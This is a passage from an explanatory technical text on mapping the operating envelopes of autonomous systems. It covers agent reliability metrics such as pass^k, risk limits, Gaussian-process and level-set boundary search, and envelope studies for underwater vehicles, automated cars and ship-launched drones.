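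Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, measured this effect in simulated data with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. The average success rate was 48 per cent, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of only 2.5 points. Running the same tasks more times cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 20 tasks.

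Repeated runs are still useful for finding out whether a system succeeds at the same task every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of software agents in simulated customer service, introduced a measure of this called pass^k. It is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If the runs of task i are independent and each succeeds with probability pᵢ, pass^k is the average of pᵢ^k. This is usually higher than the average success rate raised to the power k, as in this invented example:

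| | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| All four runs succeed | 81.5% | 9.2% | 45.3% |

Raising the average of 75 per cent to the fourth power gives only 31.6 per cent. That would be correct if the agent faced a randomly chosen task on each run. When it repeats the same task on every run, most failures occur on the hard task, and the easy one remains fairly reliable. The two calculations agree only if all tasks are equally difficult or k is 1.

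An agent's average success rate can be a poor predictor of how many tasks it completes in every run. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of runs and completed 47.5 per cent of tasks in all 20 runs (its pass^20). If every run had an independent 66.5 per cent chance of success, its pass^20 would be only 0.03 per cent. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4 per cent of runs, nine points fewer than Claude Opus 5, but its pass^20 was 17.6 per cent.

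Claude Opus 5's failures therefore seem to be concentrated in fewer tasks. This makes its envelope easier to use, as long as the operator can recognise those tasks and give them to someone else. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests treating a large gap as a warning that runs share a hidden condition, such as task difficulty or a common prompt template.

Raising the success rate observed in a few runs to the power k gives an estimate of pass^k that is too high on average, because chance overestimates of the rate raise the result by more than equal underestimates lower it. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, this method gives a pass^5 of 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With c successes in n runs, that share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from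 n. In this example, it is 55 per cent.

### When some failures are worse than others

Under a limit on the probability of failure, a late parcel counts the same as a broken leg. If the tester can assign a loss to each failure, the expected loss is the average loss per run, including runs with no loss. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over a chosen share of runs with the largest losses, such as the worst 1 per cent. The table compares three hypothetical robots over 1,000 typical runs.

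| | Robot C | Robot D | Robot E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and their cost | 10 at €500 | 9 at €50, 1 at €4,550 | 20 at €50 |
| Probability of failure | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Expected loss per run | €5 | €5 | €1 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs | €500 | €500 | €50 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of runs | €500 | €4,550 | €50 |

With a limit of 1 per cent on failures, robots C and D are acceptable and robot E is not, although E does the least damage. C and D differ only in the worst 0.1 per cent of runs, so the comparison also depends on what share of the worst runs the tester examines. Rare losses are also hard to measure. A tester who runs robot D 299 times has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing its €4,550 failure.

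In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) place measures of this kind between two older approaches, one based on the average outcome and the other on the worst possible outcome. They argue the right choice depends on the application. A tester can build an envelope from any of these measures by replacing the limit on p(θ) with a limit on the loss. When losses are hard to compare, as with parcels and injuries, separate limits for each kind of failure may be easier to defend.

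### Who sets the risk limit?

The statistical methods take ε, the highest acceptable failure rate, as given. Watson and colleagues leave it to a "domain expert" and show results for limits of 30.5, 5 and 1 per cent. An operator can derive a limit from costs. If a failed delivery costs €500 and the operator can afford to lose €5 per delivery, ε is 1 per cent. If a failure costs €50,000, ε falls to 0.01 per cent and the test takes 29,956 runs. An operator could also reasonably start from the failure rate, in the same conditions, of whatever the system replaces, such as a van with a driver.

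The limit on the failure rate should depend on how much harm is acceptable, not on the test budget. Having 60 runs available is not a reason to choose a limit of 5 per cent, even though 59 runs without a failure are enough to support it. It also matters who bears the risk. An operator can weigh lost parcels against a lower wage bill, but a pedestrian who might be hit gets none of the savings. That is a good reason for a regulator to set the limit on collisions, even if the operator sets the one on late parcels.

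### From one run to a sequence

A low limit on the risk per run can still allow a high risk over a day's work. If every delivery has a 1 per cent chance of failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 20 deliveries is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole day to 1 per cent, the limit per delivery has to be about 0.05 per cent, and showing that the system meets this limit takes 5,962 runs without a failure.

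Successive runs may also affect each other, as they do in the taxiing system that Watson and colleagues analysed. They divided the aircraft's position and heading into 15 states, and added an error state for straying more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees away from it. For each kind of light, they counted how often the neural network mistook one state for another, and combined these rates with a model of the steering. This gave the probability of reaching the error state within 20 time steps from each starting state. The starting states for which this probability is at most ε form an envelope for that scenario.

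The order of scenarios matters because the first one determines where the aircraft begins the second. When the aircraft was at least 90 per cent likely to start straight and near the centreline, the error probability was 32 per cent for a bright stretch followed by a dark one, and 37 per cent for the reverse order.

If the order is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting conditions with two properties. From anywhere in the set, every scenario must have an error probability of at most ε, and an aircraft that avoids the error state must finish within the same set. The next scenario then starts under the same guarantee, so the error probability over k scenarios in any order is at most

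1 − (1 − ε)^k

This bound does not require the scenarios to be independent, but it can be far above the true risk. They proved it with ε at 30.6 per cent for bright and dark stretches in any order, so the bound is 52 per cent for two stretches and 97 per cent for ten. They caution that these probabilities come from simplified models.

Engineers often multiply the reliabilities of several software agents without checking how one agent's failures affect another's. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested for this effect in 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When the two agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the missions where at least one did.

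Suppose one such agent checks the other's work and each fails in 10 per cent of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1 per cent of missions. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail in about 9.5 per cent, so the second agent would add almost no protection. If the mission instead needs both agents to succeed, the overlap raises the success rate from 81 to about 89.5 per cent.

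Without any assumption about how the agents' failures overlap, the guaranteed success rate can be zero. Four agents that each succeed in 75 per cent of missions might never all succeed together, because each could fail on a different quarter of the missions. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the possibilities by measuring how often agents succeed or fail together. In one four-stage pipeline, adding four such measurements to the original ten raised the guaranteed success rate from 25 to 41 per cent.

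## How is the edge found without testing everything?

Testing every cell of a fine grid takes too many runs, so testers usually run a small share of the conditions and predict the results of the others. Which conditions they should run depends on what they want to find out.

### Three aims, three sets of tests

*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (Winkelmann, Kohlhoff et al., 2021) separates three tasks in testing automated vehicles. Falsification means finding a condition in which the vehicle fails. Estimation means working out how often it will fail in use. Boundary identification means tracing the edge between the conditions it can handle and those it cannot.

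Suppose a drone lands on its pad in winds of up to 10 metres per second (m/s) and misses it in anything stronger. Three testers who don't know this have 100 runs each. The first wants to find any failure, starts with the strongest wind on the list, 16 m/s, and needs only one run. The edge could still be anywhere below 16 m/s. The second wants the failure rate in a town where the wind exceeds 10 m/s on 2 per cent of flights, and samples wind speeds as often as they occur there. About two of the 100 runs fail, which gives only a rough idea of where the edge is. The third wants to find the edge and soon makes nearly every run between 9 and 12 m/s. About half of these runs fail, but that fraction can't be used to estimate how often the drone would fail in the town. Weighting the results by how often each wind occurs there helps only for winds that the tester has tried.

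In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues tested driving software in a simulator while varying the rain, cloud, time of day, traffic, road and camera faults. When they chose scenes from a grid, 56 per cent were high-risk, compared with 66 per cent for random choice and 71 per cent for an evenly spread sequence. Two samplers that used earlier results to choose the next scene reached 83 and 92 per cent. The software was the same each time, so the differences come from the samplers. The team wanted dangerous scenes for developing safety monitors, so a higher percentage was better.

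A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that search-based and learning-based methods are approximate and cannot guarantee finding the most critical scenarios. Many of the scenarios they produce are also too extreme to count as normal operation or too easy to be informative.

For estimation, testers can run dangerous conditions more often and reweight the results, a method called importance sampling. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, cite work in which this method shortened the evaluation of a car-following scenario by a factor of up to 100,000. But testers need to know roughly which conditions are dangerous. They often learn this from human drivers' accident records, which may omit failures that only an automated vehicle would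 have.

Each aim also requires something different of the surrogate model, which predicts the results of untested conditions. Falsification only requires the model to rank conditions by danger, while tracing an edge requires accurate predictions along the whole edge. Estimation requires probabilities that are right on average, so that about a tenth of the conditions given a 10 per cent chance of failure do fail.

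### Gaussian processes

A common surrogate model for this work is the Gaussian process. For each untested condition, it gives a normal distribution of possible results, whose mean is the predicted result and whose standard deviation measures how uncertain the prediction is. The model assumes that results at neighbouring conditions are correlated, so each completed run narrows the range of likely results nearby. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

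These models can serve any of the three aims. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) fits one to completed driving simulations and uses it to search for critical scenarios, which is falsification. Tracing an edge requires some assumption of this kind. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) call the task "a hopeless endeavor" if the tester has few samples and assumes nothing about the function.

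Most Gaussian processes require a computer, but the one that describes Brownian motion, the random drift of a particle, is easy to calculate by hand. Between two neighbouring runs at conditions a and b, the predicted result follows a straight line from one result to the other. The standard deviation at a condition x between them is

s × √( (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a) )

where s sets how much the result can vary over a short distance. The standard deviation is zero at both runs and largest halfway between them.

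In the drone example, the margin is the distance in metres between the landing point and the edge of the pad, negative for landings outside it. A simulator that gives the same result every time returns a margin of 2.8 m in still air and −2.0 m at 16 m/s. With s at 0.25, the predicted margin at 8 m/s is 0.4 m, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The range within two standard deviations, or about 95 per cent confidence, is −0.6 to 1.4 m. This range includes zero, so the drone may or may not land on the pad at that speed.

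### Level-set estimation by hand

Level-set estimation uses these ranges to map the envelope. A tester labels a condition inside the envelope when its whole range is on the safe side of the limit, outside when the whole range is on the other side, and undecided when the range includes the limit. The tester next runs the undecided condition with the highest ambiguity, which in this example is two standard deviations minus the distance between the predicted margin and the limit.

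With a limit of 0 m and whole-number wind speeds from 0 to 16 m/s, the two runs leave six speeds undecided. The standard deviation is largest at 8 m/s, where the ambiguity is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. But at 9 m/s the predicted margin is only 0.1 m, and the ambiguity is 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, so the tester runs 9 m/s next. The rest of the test might go like this:

| Latest result | Inside | Undecided | Outside | Next run |
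|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m at 0 m/s and −2.0 m at 16 m/s | 0–6 | 7–12 | 13–16 | 9 |
| 0.7 m at 9 m/s | 0–9 | 10–12 | 13–16 | 11 |
| −0.3 m at 11 m/s | 0–9 | 10 | 11–16 | 10 |
| 0.3 m at 10 m/s | 0–10 | none | 11–16 | stop |

Five runs are enough to label all 17 speeds. Repeatedly halving the range would take about as many runs, but it assumes that more wind never helps, and it searches only one parameter at a time. The level-set rule also works when the margin rises and falls, and with several parameters at once.

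Gotovos and colleagues tested the rule on delays in reaching internet servers around the world and on algae in Lake Zurich. It performed about as well as an older rule called straddle, which is nearly the same as the calculation above. Both performed clearly better than a rule that always samples where the standard deviation is largest, because that rule takes many measurements in places far above or below the limit.

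They also proved that the rule eventually labels every point correctly, to within a chosen tolerance and with a chosen confidence. The proof needs wider ranges than two standard deviations. With N candidate conditions and a probability δ of any error, the multiplier at step t is

√( 2 ln( N π² t² / (6δ) ) )

For 17 wind speeds and a δ of 5 per cent, this is 3.6 at the first step and 4.4 at the fifth. The experiments used a constant 3 because the proven values are cautious. The guarantee also assumes that the margin varies as the chosen Gaussian process describes, and testers rarely know whether it does.

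Simulators can often run many tests in parallel, but the 30 most ambiguous conditions tend to be near-duplicates. With a Gaussian process, the tester can avoid this by picking one condition, updating the standard deviations as if that run were complete, and then picking the next. This works because the standard deviations depend on where the runs are, not on their results. Gotovos and colleagues lost little accuracy when they chose batches of 30 this way.

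The margin usually varies from run to run. If it varies symmetrically around an average of 0 m, half of the landings miss the pad, so an edge traced at 0 m marks a failure rate of 50 per cent. For a risk limit of 1 per cent, the tester has to trace the edge at a higher average margin. If the variation is normal with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, that margin is 2.33 × 0.4 = 0.93 m. The predicted margin in the example falls to that level at about 8 m/s, so the envelope would end there instead of at 10 m/s.

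Conditions very close to the limit can also use up the available test runs. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) warns that a search that always tests the point with the least certain label may get "stuck" on such points, even after their standard deviations have become small. A tolerance helps because it lets the tester accept either label for a point almost exactly at the limit. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) instead proposes choosing the run that should most enlarge the region known to be above the limit. This suits an operator who needs a usable envelope quickly and can find the exact edge later.

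### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help US military test ranges choose a few informative live tests. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version that searches for performance boundaries, where the outcome changes abruptly, so testers don't have to set a limit in advance.

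The method was tested on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to cross a 2 km area to a goal and then return to a recovery point before its battery runs out. The area contains three square obstacles, each 400 m wide, whose east and north positions can vary, which gives six parameters. If the vehicle estimates that the remaining route is too long for its battery, it turns back. Each run gets one score for reaching the goal and another for returning safely. A grid with ten values per parameter would have a million scenarios, which would take 114 years to run on one computer at an hour each.

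RAPT fits a Gaussian process to the completed runs. For each candidate scenario, it multiplies the predicted slope (how fast the score changes) by a measure of the uncertainty. It simulates the scenarios where this product is high, refits the model and repeats. The slope directs the search towards possible boundaries, and the uncertainty keeps it from repeatedly running almost the same scenario.

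In the drone example, after the run at 9 m/s, the predicted margin falls by 0.23 m per m/s below that speed and by 0.39 m per m/s above it. RAPT would next test 12 or 13 m/s, where slope times standard deviation is highest, while level-set estimation would test 11 m/s. The methods can also find different edges. If the margin suddenly fell from 10 m to 5 m, RAPT would report a performance boundary even though the drone lands safely on both sides. If the margin declined gently through zero, the envelope would have an edge there but no performance boundary. RAPT is therefore better at showing where a system's behaviour changes, and level-set estimation is better at finding an envelope for a given limit.

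After the simulations, RAPT sorts them by outcome. This is simple for pass/fail scores. For continuous scores it uses mean-shift clustering, which groups similar values without a preset number of groups. A second algorithm, DBSCAN, then groups scenarios that have the same outcome and lie close together in the scenario space. Finally, RAPT pairs each scenario with its nearest neighbour in a group with a different outcome, and keeps the pairs that are close enough. Part of the boundary lies between the two scenarios in each pair, and testers can run both with the real vehicle on a test range.

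Mullins and colleagues checked the method on mathematical functions with known boundaries. The search covered nearly all the boundaries in fewer than half the runs that Latin hypercube sampling needed. Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into equal intervals and tests every interval once. They then tested the sorting step separately on evenly spread samples, so that a poor search could not affect the result. They compared mean-shift clustering with a simpler method that keeps the 10 per cent of samples with the steepest slopes. In the table, precision is the share of flagged samples that lie near a boundary, and recall is the share of samples near a boundary that the method flags.

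| Function | Samples | Steepest 10%: precision / recall | Mean shift: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom2d (hills, cliffs and noise) | 5,000 | 75.6% / 57.6% | 50.2% / 86.1% |
| Plates2d (flat areas with sharp edges) | 5,000 | 96.6% / 33.4% | 100% / 87.7% |
| Plates3d (the same with three parameters) | 15,000 | 83.8% / 89.2% | 100% / 60.5% |

On Plates2d, every sample that mean shift flagged was near a boundary, but it missed about one in eight of the samples near one. The other method's recall was low, probably because it flags a fixed share of the samples. If it flagged 500 of the 5,000, the figures imply that about 1,450 were near a boundary, so it could have found at most about a third of them. Mean shift did worse with three parameters, even with three times as many samples. Spread evenly, 5,000 points in two dimensions are about 1/71 of the range apart, while 15,000 points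 in three dimensions are about 1/25 of the range apart. Wider gaps make it harder to find a close neighbour on the other side of a boundary.

### When the same scenario ends differently

Unlike real vehicles, the 2017 simulation gave the same result whenever the team repeated a scenario. In Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, the vehicle's navigation system drifts and the ocean current varies. The vehicle can detect obstacles by sonar, but it must know its own position to avoid no-go areas.

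They also introduced a score tree. Mission success and safety success are at the top, each scored as a pass or a fail. Mission success depends on things like reaching waypoints and sending data, while safety success depends on avoiding obstacles and no-go areas and returning to the recovery point. Continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, are at the bottom. Engineers choose the limits that turn these measurements into passes and fails. Adding more measurements can reveal more kinds of boundary, but the search then explores each kind less thoroughly.

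Researchers generated 40,000 scenarios by varying five parameters, which set the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area. They ran each scenario ten times to see how much the outcomes varied. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in one run, stayed safe without completing its mission in another, and completed its mission unsafely in a third. Ten runs per scenario are enough to find conditions with unpredictable outcomes, but not to show that a condition meets a low risk limit.

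With no drift, the boundaries in the underwater mission were distinct lines. At a drift of 0.3 m/s they were broader, and at 1 m/s broader still and scattered, because neighbouring scenarios often ended differently by chance. With enough drift, the method classifies the whole scenario space as boundary.

Adaptive search also has difficulty when the boundary is blurred. By 2019, the best version looked for areas with varied outcomes that were far from earlier runs. Mullins and colleagues tested it on artificial functions whose boundaries they could blur. As the standard deviation of the boundary's width rose from 0 to 0.4, the search placed fewer samples near the true boundary. At 0.35, it began spreading samples evenly, like a method that ignores earlier results. They consider this appropriate because by then the outcomes overlap everywhere and contain too little information to guide the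 search.

To fix this, the team clustered the runs by continuous margins instead of by passes and fails. A vehicle that passes 1 m outside a no-go area and one that cuts 1 m into it get opposite safety scores, but they may have followed almost the same route, and their distances to a waypoint will be similar. When the team used the distances to the waypoint and the recovery point, the boundaries stayed in the same places as the drift increased, even when the vehicle consistently missed its target. A faster clustering algorithm cut the time to analyse 66 measurements from two hours to about 20 seconds.

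The remedy is only partial because these boundaries show where the vehicle changes its plan, for instance where it decides to turn back, rather than where its operating envelope ends. They help engineers separate poor navigation from poor decisions. But a vehicle can have sharp boundaries between its plans and still miss its target in every scenario, in which case it has no operating envelope for that mission.

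### Automated cars

Batsch and colleagues used a Gaussian process to predict collisions directly. In their simulation, a car with radar approaches the end of a traffic jam on a bend with a 50 m radius. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam from 5 to 20 km/h, and the angle of the radar's field of view from 10 to 25 degrees. Strictly speaking, the radar is part of the car, so changing the angle changes the system being tested.

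Because each test either ends in a collision or doesn't, the study used Gaussian process classification. This method converts the model's output, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. The estimated edge lies where a collision and a safe outcome are equally likely.

The study chose scenarios at random and with Latin hypercube sampling, making a set of 100 and a set of 1,000 with each method. It held back a tenth of each set to check the model's predictions. With the small sets, the model made no errors on the ten random test scenarios and one on the ten from the Latin hypercube, but ten scenarios are too few to show which sampling method is better. Comparing the two estimated edges is more informative, because where they differ, at least one must be wrong. The largest gap between them was 4.5 with the small sets and 1.25 with the large ones, in a distance that mixes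 km/h and degrees. Even where the edges agree, both could be wrong.

In one pair of simulated scenarios, small differences in speed and radar angle separated a collision from a safe outcome. The car collided when travelling at 47.27 km/h behind a vehicle moving at 15.76 km/h, with a radar angle of 11.36 degrees. It avoided a collision at 46.97 km/h behind a vehicle moving at 15.30 km/h, with an angle of 13.33 degrees. The model placed a point on the edge at a car speed of 47.25 km/h, a lead vehicle speed of 15.5 km/h and an angle of 12.25 degrees.

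Batsch and colleagues chose all their scenarios in advance, while Winkelmann and colleagues used earlier results to guide the choice. Winkelmann's group compared four kinds of surrogate model on four driving tasks, from emergency braking to parking, with 5 to 20 parameters. For guided selection, they gave each scenario a priority of 1 − 2|P − 0.5|, where P is the predicted probability of a critical result. The priority is 1 when P is 50 per cent and 0 when P is 0 or 100 per cent. Ten thousand evenly spread parking scenarios contained only about ten critical ones, and every model predicted those poorly. With guided selection, the worst model often predicted critical scenarios better than the best model did with evenly spread samples.

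Three of the four models could make finding 90 per cent of the critical scenarios at least a hundred times more efficient than random choice. The last 10 per cent were much harder to find. For example, if 1,000 of a million scenarios are critical, a model might flag 9,000 scenarios that include 900 of the critical ones, or one in ten. The other 100 would be scattered among the 991,000 scenarios that the model had classified as safe. In some of the team's tests, the models were no better than random search at finding all the remaining cases.

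### Edges that are cliffs

Gaussian processes usually assume that performance changes smoothly, so they can misplace a boundary where it jumps. If a drone's margin drops from 2 m to −1 m without passing through the values in between, a smooth model will still draw a slope across the drop. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) therefore discards the margin and keeps only which side of the limit each run fell on. It then fits a support vector machine, which places the dividing surface as far as possible from the nearest runs on either side.

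Betti and colleagues' method generates many candidate scenarios along the estimated edge and runs a batch that is well spread out. Choosing the scenarios closest to the estimated edge works less well because the runs bunch together. On one curved test edge, that approach missed whole stretches, and the largest distance between the true and estimated edges was greater than with random sampling. The share of correctly labelled scenarios can hide such gaps, since two methods can have similar shares and still produce quite different estimates of the edge. The advantage of Betti and colleagues' method grew as the number of parameters increased from two to six.

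This advice seems to conflict with that of Mullins and colleagues, who switched from pass/fail results to margins, but the two teams had different problems. Margins help when chance decides which side of a limit a run ends on, while pass/fail results help when the margin itself changes abruptly. Betti and colleagues used simulators that give the same result every time and left noisy ones for later work. A real vehicle can have both random outcomes and abrupt changes in margin.

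Other recent work uses surrogates to reduce the number of computationally demanding simulations. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) predicts how close a drone will come to obstacles, so testers can pick out potentially critical cases before running a detailed simulation. *A Multi-output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation* (2025) looks for the performance boundaries of groups of drones. According to the paper, these boundaries usually take up only a small part of the scenario space, and training requires much more computation as the number of samples or outputs grows. For an ordinary Gaussian process, computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so training on ten times as many runs takes about a thousand times as long.

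### Many parameters and hidden pockets

The number of runs is a more basic limit than computing time. With d parameters and ten values for each, a full grid has 10^d points. The edge has one dimension fewer than the scenario space, so even a search that wastes no runs needs roughly 10^(d−1) of them to trace it at the same spacing, about as many as a full grid with one parameter removed.

| Parameters | Full grid | Along the edge only | Random runs to find a small pocket |
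|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 299 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,995 |
| 6 | 1 million | 100,000 | 3 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1 billion | 30 billion |

The last column gives the number of random runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of hitting a pocket of failure that covers a tenth of each parameter's range. Such a pocket fills 1 per cent of the scenario space with two parameters and one millionth with six.

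Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, treat each test as covering a small sphere of similar scenarios. If the sphere's radius is a tenth of each parameter's range, one test covers about 3 per cent of the space with two parameters, but only 0.0005 per cent with six. They conclude that it is hard to both find critical scenarios quickly and cover the whole space.

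Yet Winkelmann and colleagues got useful results with 20 parameters, and found that accuracy depended more on how complicated the system's behaviour was than on the number of parameters. Twenty well-chosen points are enough to locate a perfectly flat edge in a space with 20 parameters, and a parameter that has no effect adds little difficulty once the model has learned to ignore it. Surrogate models can therefore handle many parameters if the edge is simple. But the tester cannot know whether the edge is simple without testing, and leaving out parameters to save runs may hide a condition that matters.

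Falsification is less affected, because it only has to find some of the failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes each driving scene with 384 numbers and searches for a small set of failures that vary in severity and conditions. Such a set helps engineers fix the system, but it does not mark the whole boundary of the region where the system is safe.

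Edge-tracing methods have the most trouble finding isolated pockets of failure. Suppose a software fault makes the drone swing off its pad in winds near 4 m/s. After the five runs in the worked example, the predicted margin at that speed is 1.87 m, with a standard deviation of 0.37 m. The model therefore gives a chance of less than one in a million that the drone misses the pad, so the speed is classed as inside the envelope. No run took place between 0 and 9 m/s, so this confidence comes entirely from the assumption that the margin changes slowly. If the tester had allowed for faster changes by setting s to 1 instead of 0.25, the first two runs would have left 14 speeds undecided instead of six.

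A search that concentrates on the edge it has already found makes such a pocket even harder to discover. Betti and colleagues criticise older methods for poorly handling edges that come in several pieces, but the edge was always a single piece in their own two-dimensional test functions. To look for missed pockets, a tester can set aside some runs to cover the space evenly, whatever the model predicts. If 200 of 1,000 runs are random, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one lands in a pocket that fills 1 per cent of the space, and an 18 per cent chance if the pocket fills 0.1 per cent. For the six-parameter pocket in the table, the chance is 0.02 per cent.

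## How is the envelope of a physical machine mapped?

Navies map operating envelopes for helicopters that land on ships, and a group led from the University of Liverpool has adapted their method for drones. Robots that learn from demonstrations need a different approach, because their engineers often cannot predict which conditions will cause trouble.

### Ship-helicopter operating limits

A ship-helicopter operating limit is a chart of the winds in which one type of helicopter may take off from and land on one class of ship. Its two scenario parameters are the speed and direction of the wind relative to the ship. Direction matters because the ship's structure disturbs the air around the landing deck.

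To draw the chart, test pilots land in different winds and rate each landing from 1 to 5 on the Deck Interface Pilot Effort Scale. The rating reflects how hard the pilot had to work to stay in control, and how accurate and consistent the flying was. The pilot also judges whether an average pilot could have made the same landing. A rating of 3 or less means the landing was safe, so the edge of the envelope runs between winds rated 3 and winds rated 4.

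These ratings give more information than a count of successful landings. Three successes in the same wind would support an upper limit no lower than 63 per cent on the failure rate, whereas a pilot who almost lost control but landed safely can report how close the landing came to failure. The rating is still one person's judgement of difficulty, and a rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of failure.

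Sea trials are expensive and can take weeks, and the weather may not provide every wind the navy wants to test. Untested winds stay outside the published region, even if the helicopter could have handled them. *Towards the Determination of Safe Operating Envelopes for Autonomous UAS* (Page, Dadswell et al., 2021) gives this as a reason why published limits can be more cautious than necessary. Navies now put pilots in simulators first to find out which winds are most worth testing at sea. The UK did this extensively before the F-35B fighter's first trials on the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth.

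### A drone with no pilot to ask

An autonomous drone has no pilot on board to rate the effort of flying it. Earlier researchers had replaced the test pilot with a computer model of one. They could predict a ship's limits accurately this way but could not explain what caused them. Page and colleagues instead used each simulated flight to calculate separate scores for three parts of the drone.

The drone is a simulated Align T-Rex 700E, a hobby helicopter with a 1.6 m rotor and a maximum take-off mass of 5.2 kg. Its mission is to fly to one leg of an oil rig and hover there for an inspection. A route planner chooses a path around the legs that is meant to avoid the turbulent air downwind of them. The guidance system turns this path into target speeds and headings, and the controller uses actuators to move the helicopter's controls to match those targets.

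Each score is a cost function, which rises as performance gets worse. With the notation simplified, the three are

actuators: F_A = average of |x − 0.5| / (0.5 − S_A)

controller: F_C = average of |target − actual| / S_C

guidance: F_G = average of d / S_G

Here x is an actuator's position on a scale from 0 to 1, and S_A is the share of its travel it should keep in reserve. The controller's score compares the target heading and speeds with the actual ones, and S_C is the permitted error. The distance from the planned path is d, and S_G is the permitted distance. The averages are over time. The actuator score uses the worst of the four actuators, and the controller score uses the worst of the four controlled quantities. A score above 1 means the part has failed to meet its specification.

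For their main results, the team required a reserve of 15 per cent and allowed errors of 1.25 degrees in heading, 0.35 m/s in speed and 3 m from the path. With that reserve, an actuator held at 0.8 scores 0.3/0.35, or 0.86, and passes. At 0.9 it scores 1.14 and fails, although it still has a tenth of its travel left. The drone needs the reserve to respond to unexpected disturbances.

Averaging can hide short lapses. If the drone flies 2 m from its path for 50 seconds and 6 m from it for another 10, the average distance is 2.67 m. That gives a score of 0.89, so the flight passes. To keep long stretches of good flying from hiding a bad one, the team scored each leg of the route separately and used the worst score. If the last 10 seconds were a separate leg, that leg would score 2 and the flight would fail. An actuator reaching the end of its travel, a loss of stability or a collision is too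 serious to average, and counts as a failure however brief it is.

### From single flights to an envelope

The simulations covered 40 wind speeds, in steps of 1 knot (about 0.5 m/s), from 72 directions, which gave 2,880 wind conditions for each mission. Four combinations of starting point and destination brought the total to 11,520 simulated flights, which took just under 13 hours on one desktop computer.

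One run per condition was enough because the simulated wind was steady, so p(θ) was in effect either 0 or 1. With random gusts, showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would take at least 299 runs per condition, or about 40 days of computing per mission at the same speed.

For each wind direction, the envelope ends at the first wind speed at which a score rises above 1. Page, Dadswell and Jump (2021), in *Non-Linear Dynamics Simulation-Based Testing to Create Operating Envelopes*, add that the envelope cannot contain holes. If the drone passes in winds of up to 6 knots, fails at 7 and passes again at 8 and 9, the envelope stops at 6. It excludes 8 and 9 because a pilot could fly safely at those speeds only if the wind never dropped to 7 knots during the flight, and nobody can guarantee that.

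Successes of this kind occurred in the simulations, for example with wind from 240 degrees, so the risk for this drone can fall as the wind gets stronger. One likely cause is that the route planner can choose a slightly different path in each wind.

The planner also produces narrow spikes in the envelopes. This helicopter flies better into the wind than across it, so it tolerates more wind when most of its route points into the wind. If the wind shifts by 5 degrees, the planner may choose a route with more crosswind, which lowers the limit. A spike that narrow is of little use to an operator because real winds often vary by more than 5 degrees within minutes. The rule against holes doesn't remove spikes because it applies to each direction separately. An operator could trim them by using the lowest limit among neighbouring directions.

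### Tighter and looser specifications

Once the flights were complete, Page and colleagues could score them again with different specifications. Each new set of envelopes took 11 minutes to calculate. They tried five values of each specification, between these extremes:

| Specification | Strictest | Loosest |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator travel kept in reserve | 25% | 5% |
| Heading error | 0.75° | 1.75° |
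| Speed error | 0.25 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| Distance from the path | 1 m | 5 m |

As expected, stricter specifications generally gave smaller envelopes. For the actuators and guidance, only fairly large changes in the specification moved the edge far. The edge was much more sensitive to the controller's specifications, where the whole range tested was only 1 degree of heading and 0.2 m/s of speed. Whoever sets those limits has to choose them carefully, and the simulator has to predict errors of that size correctly.

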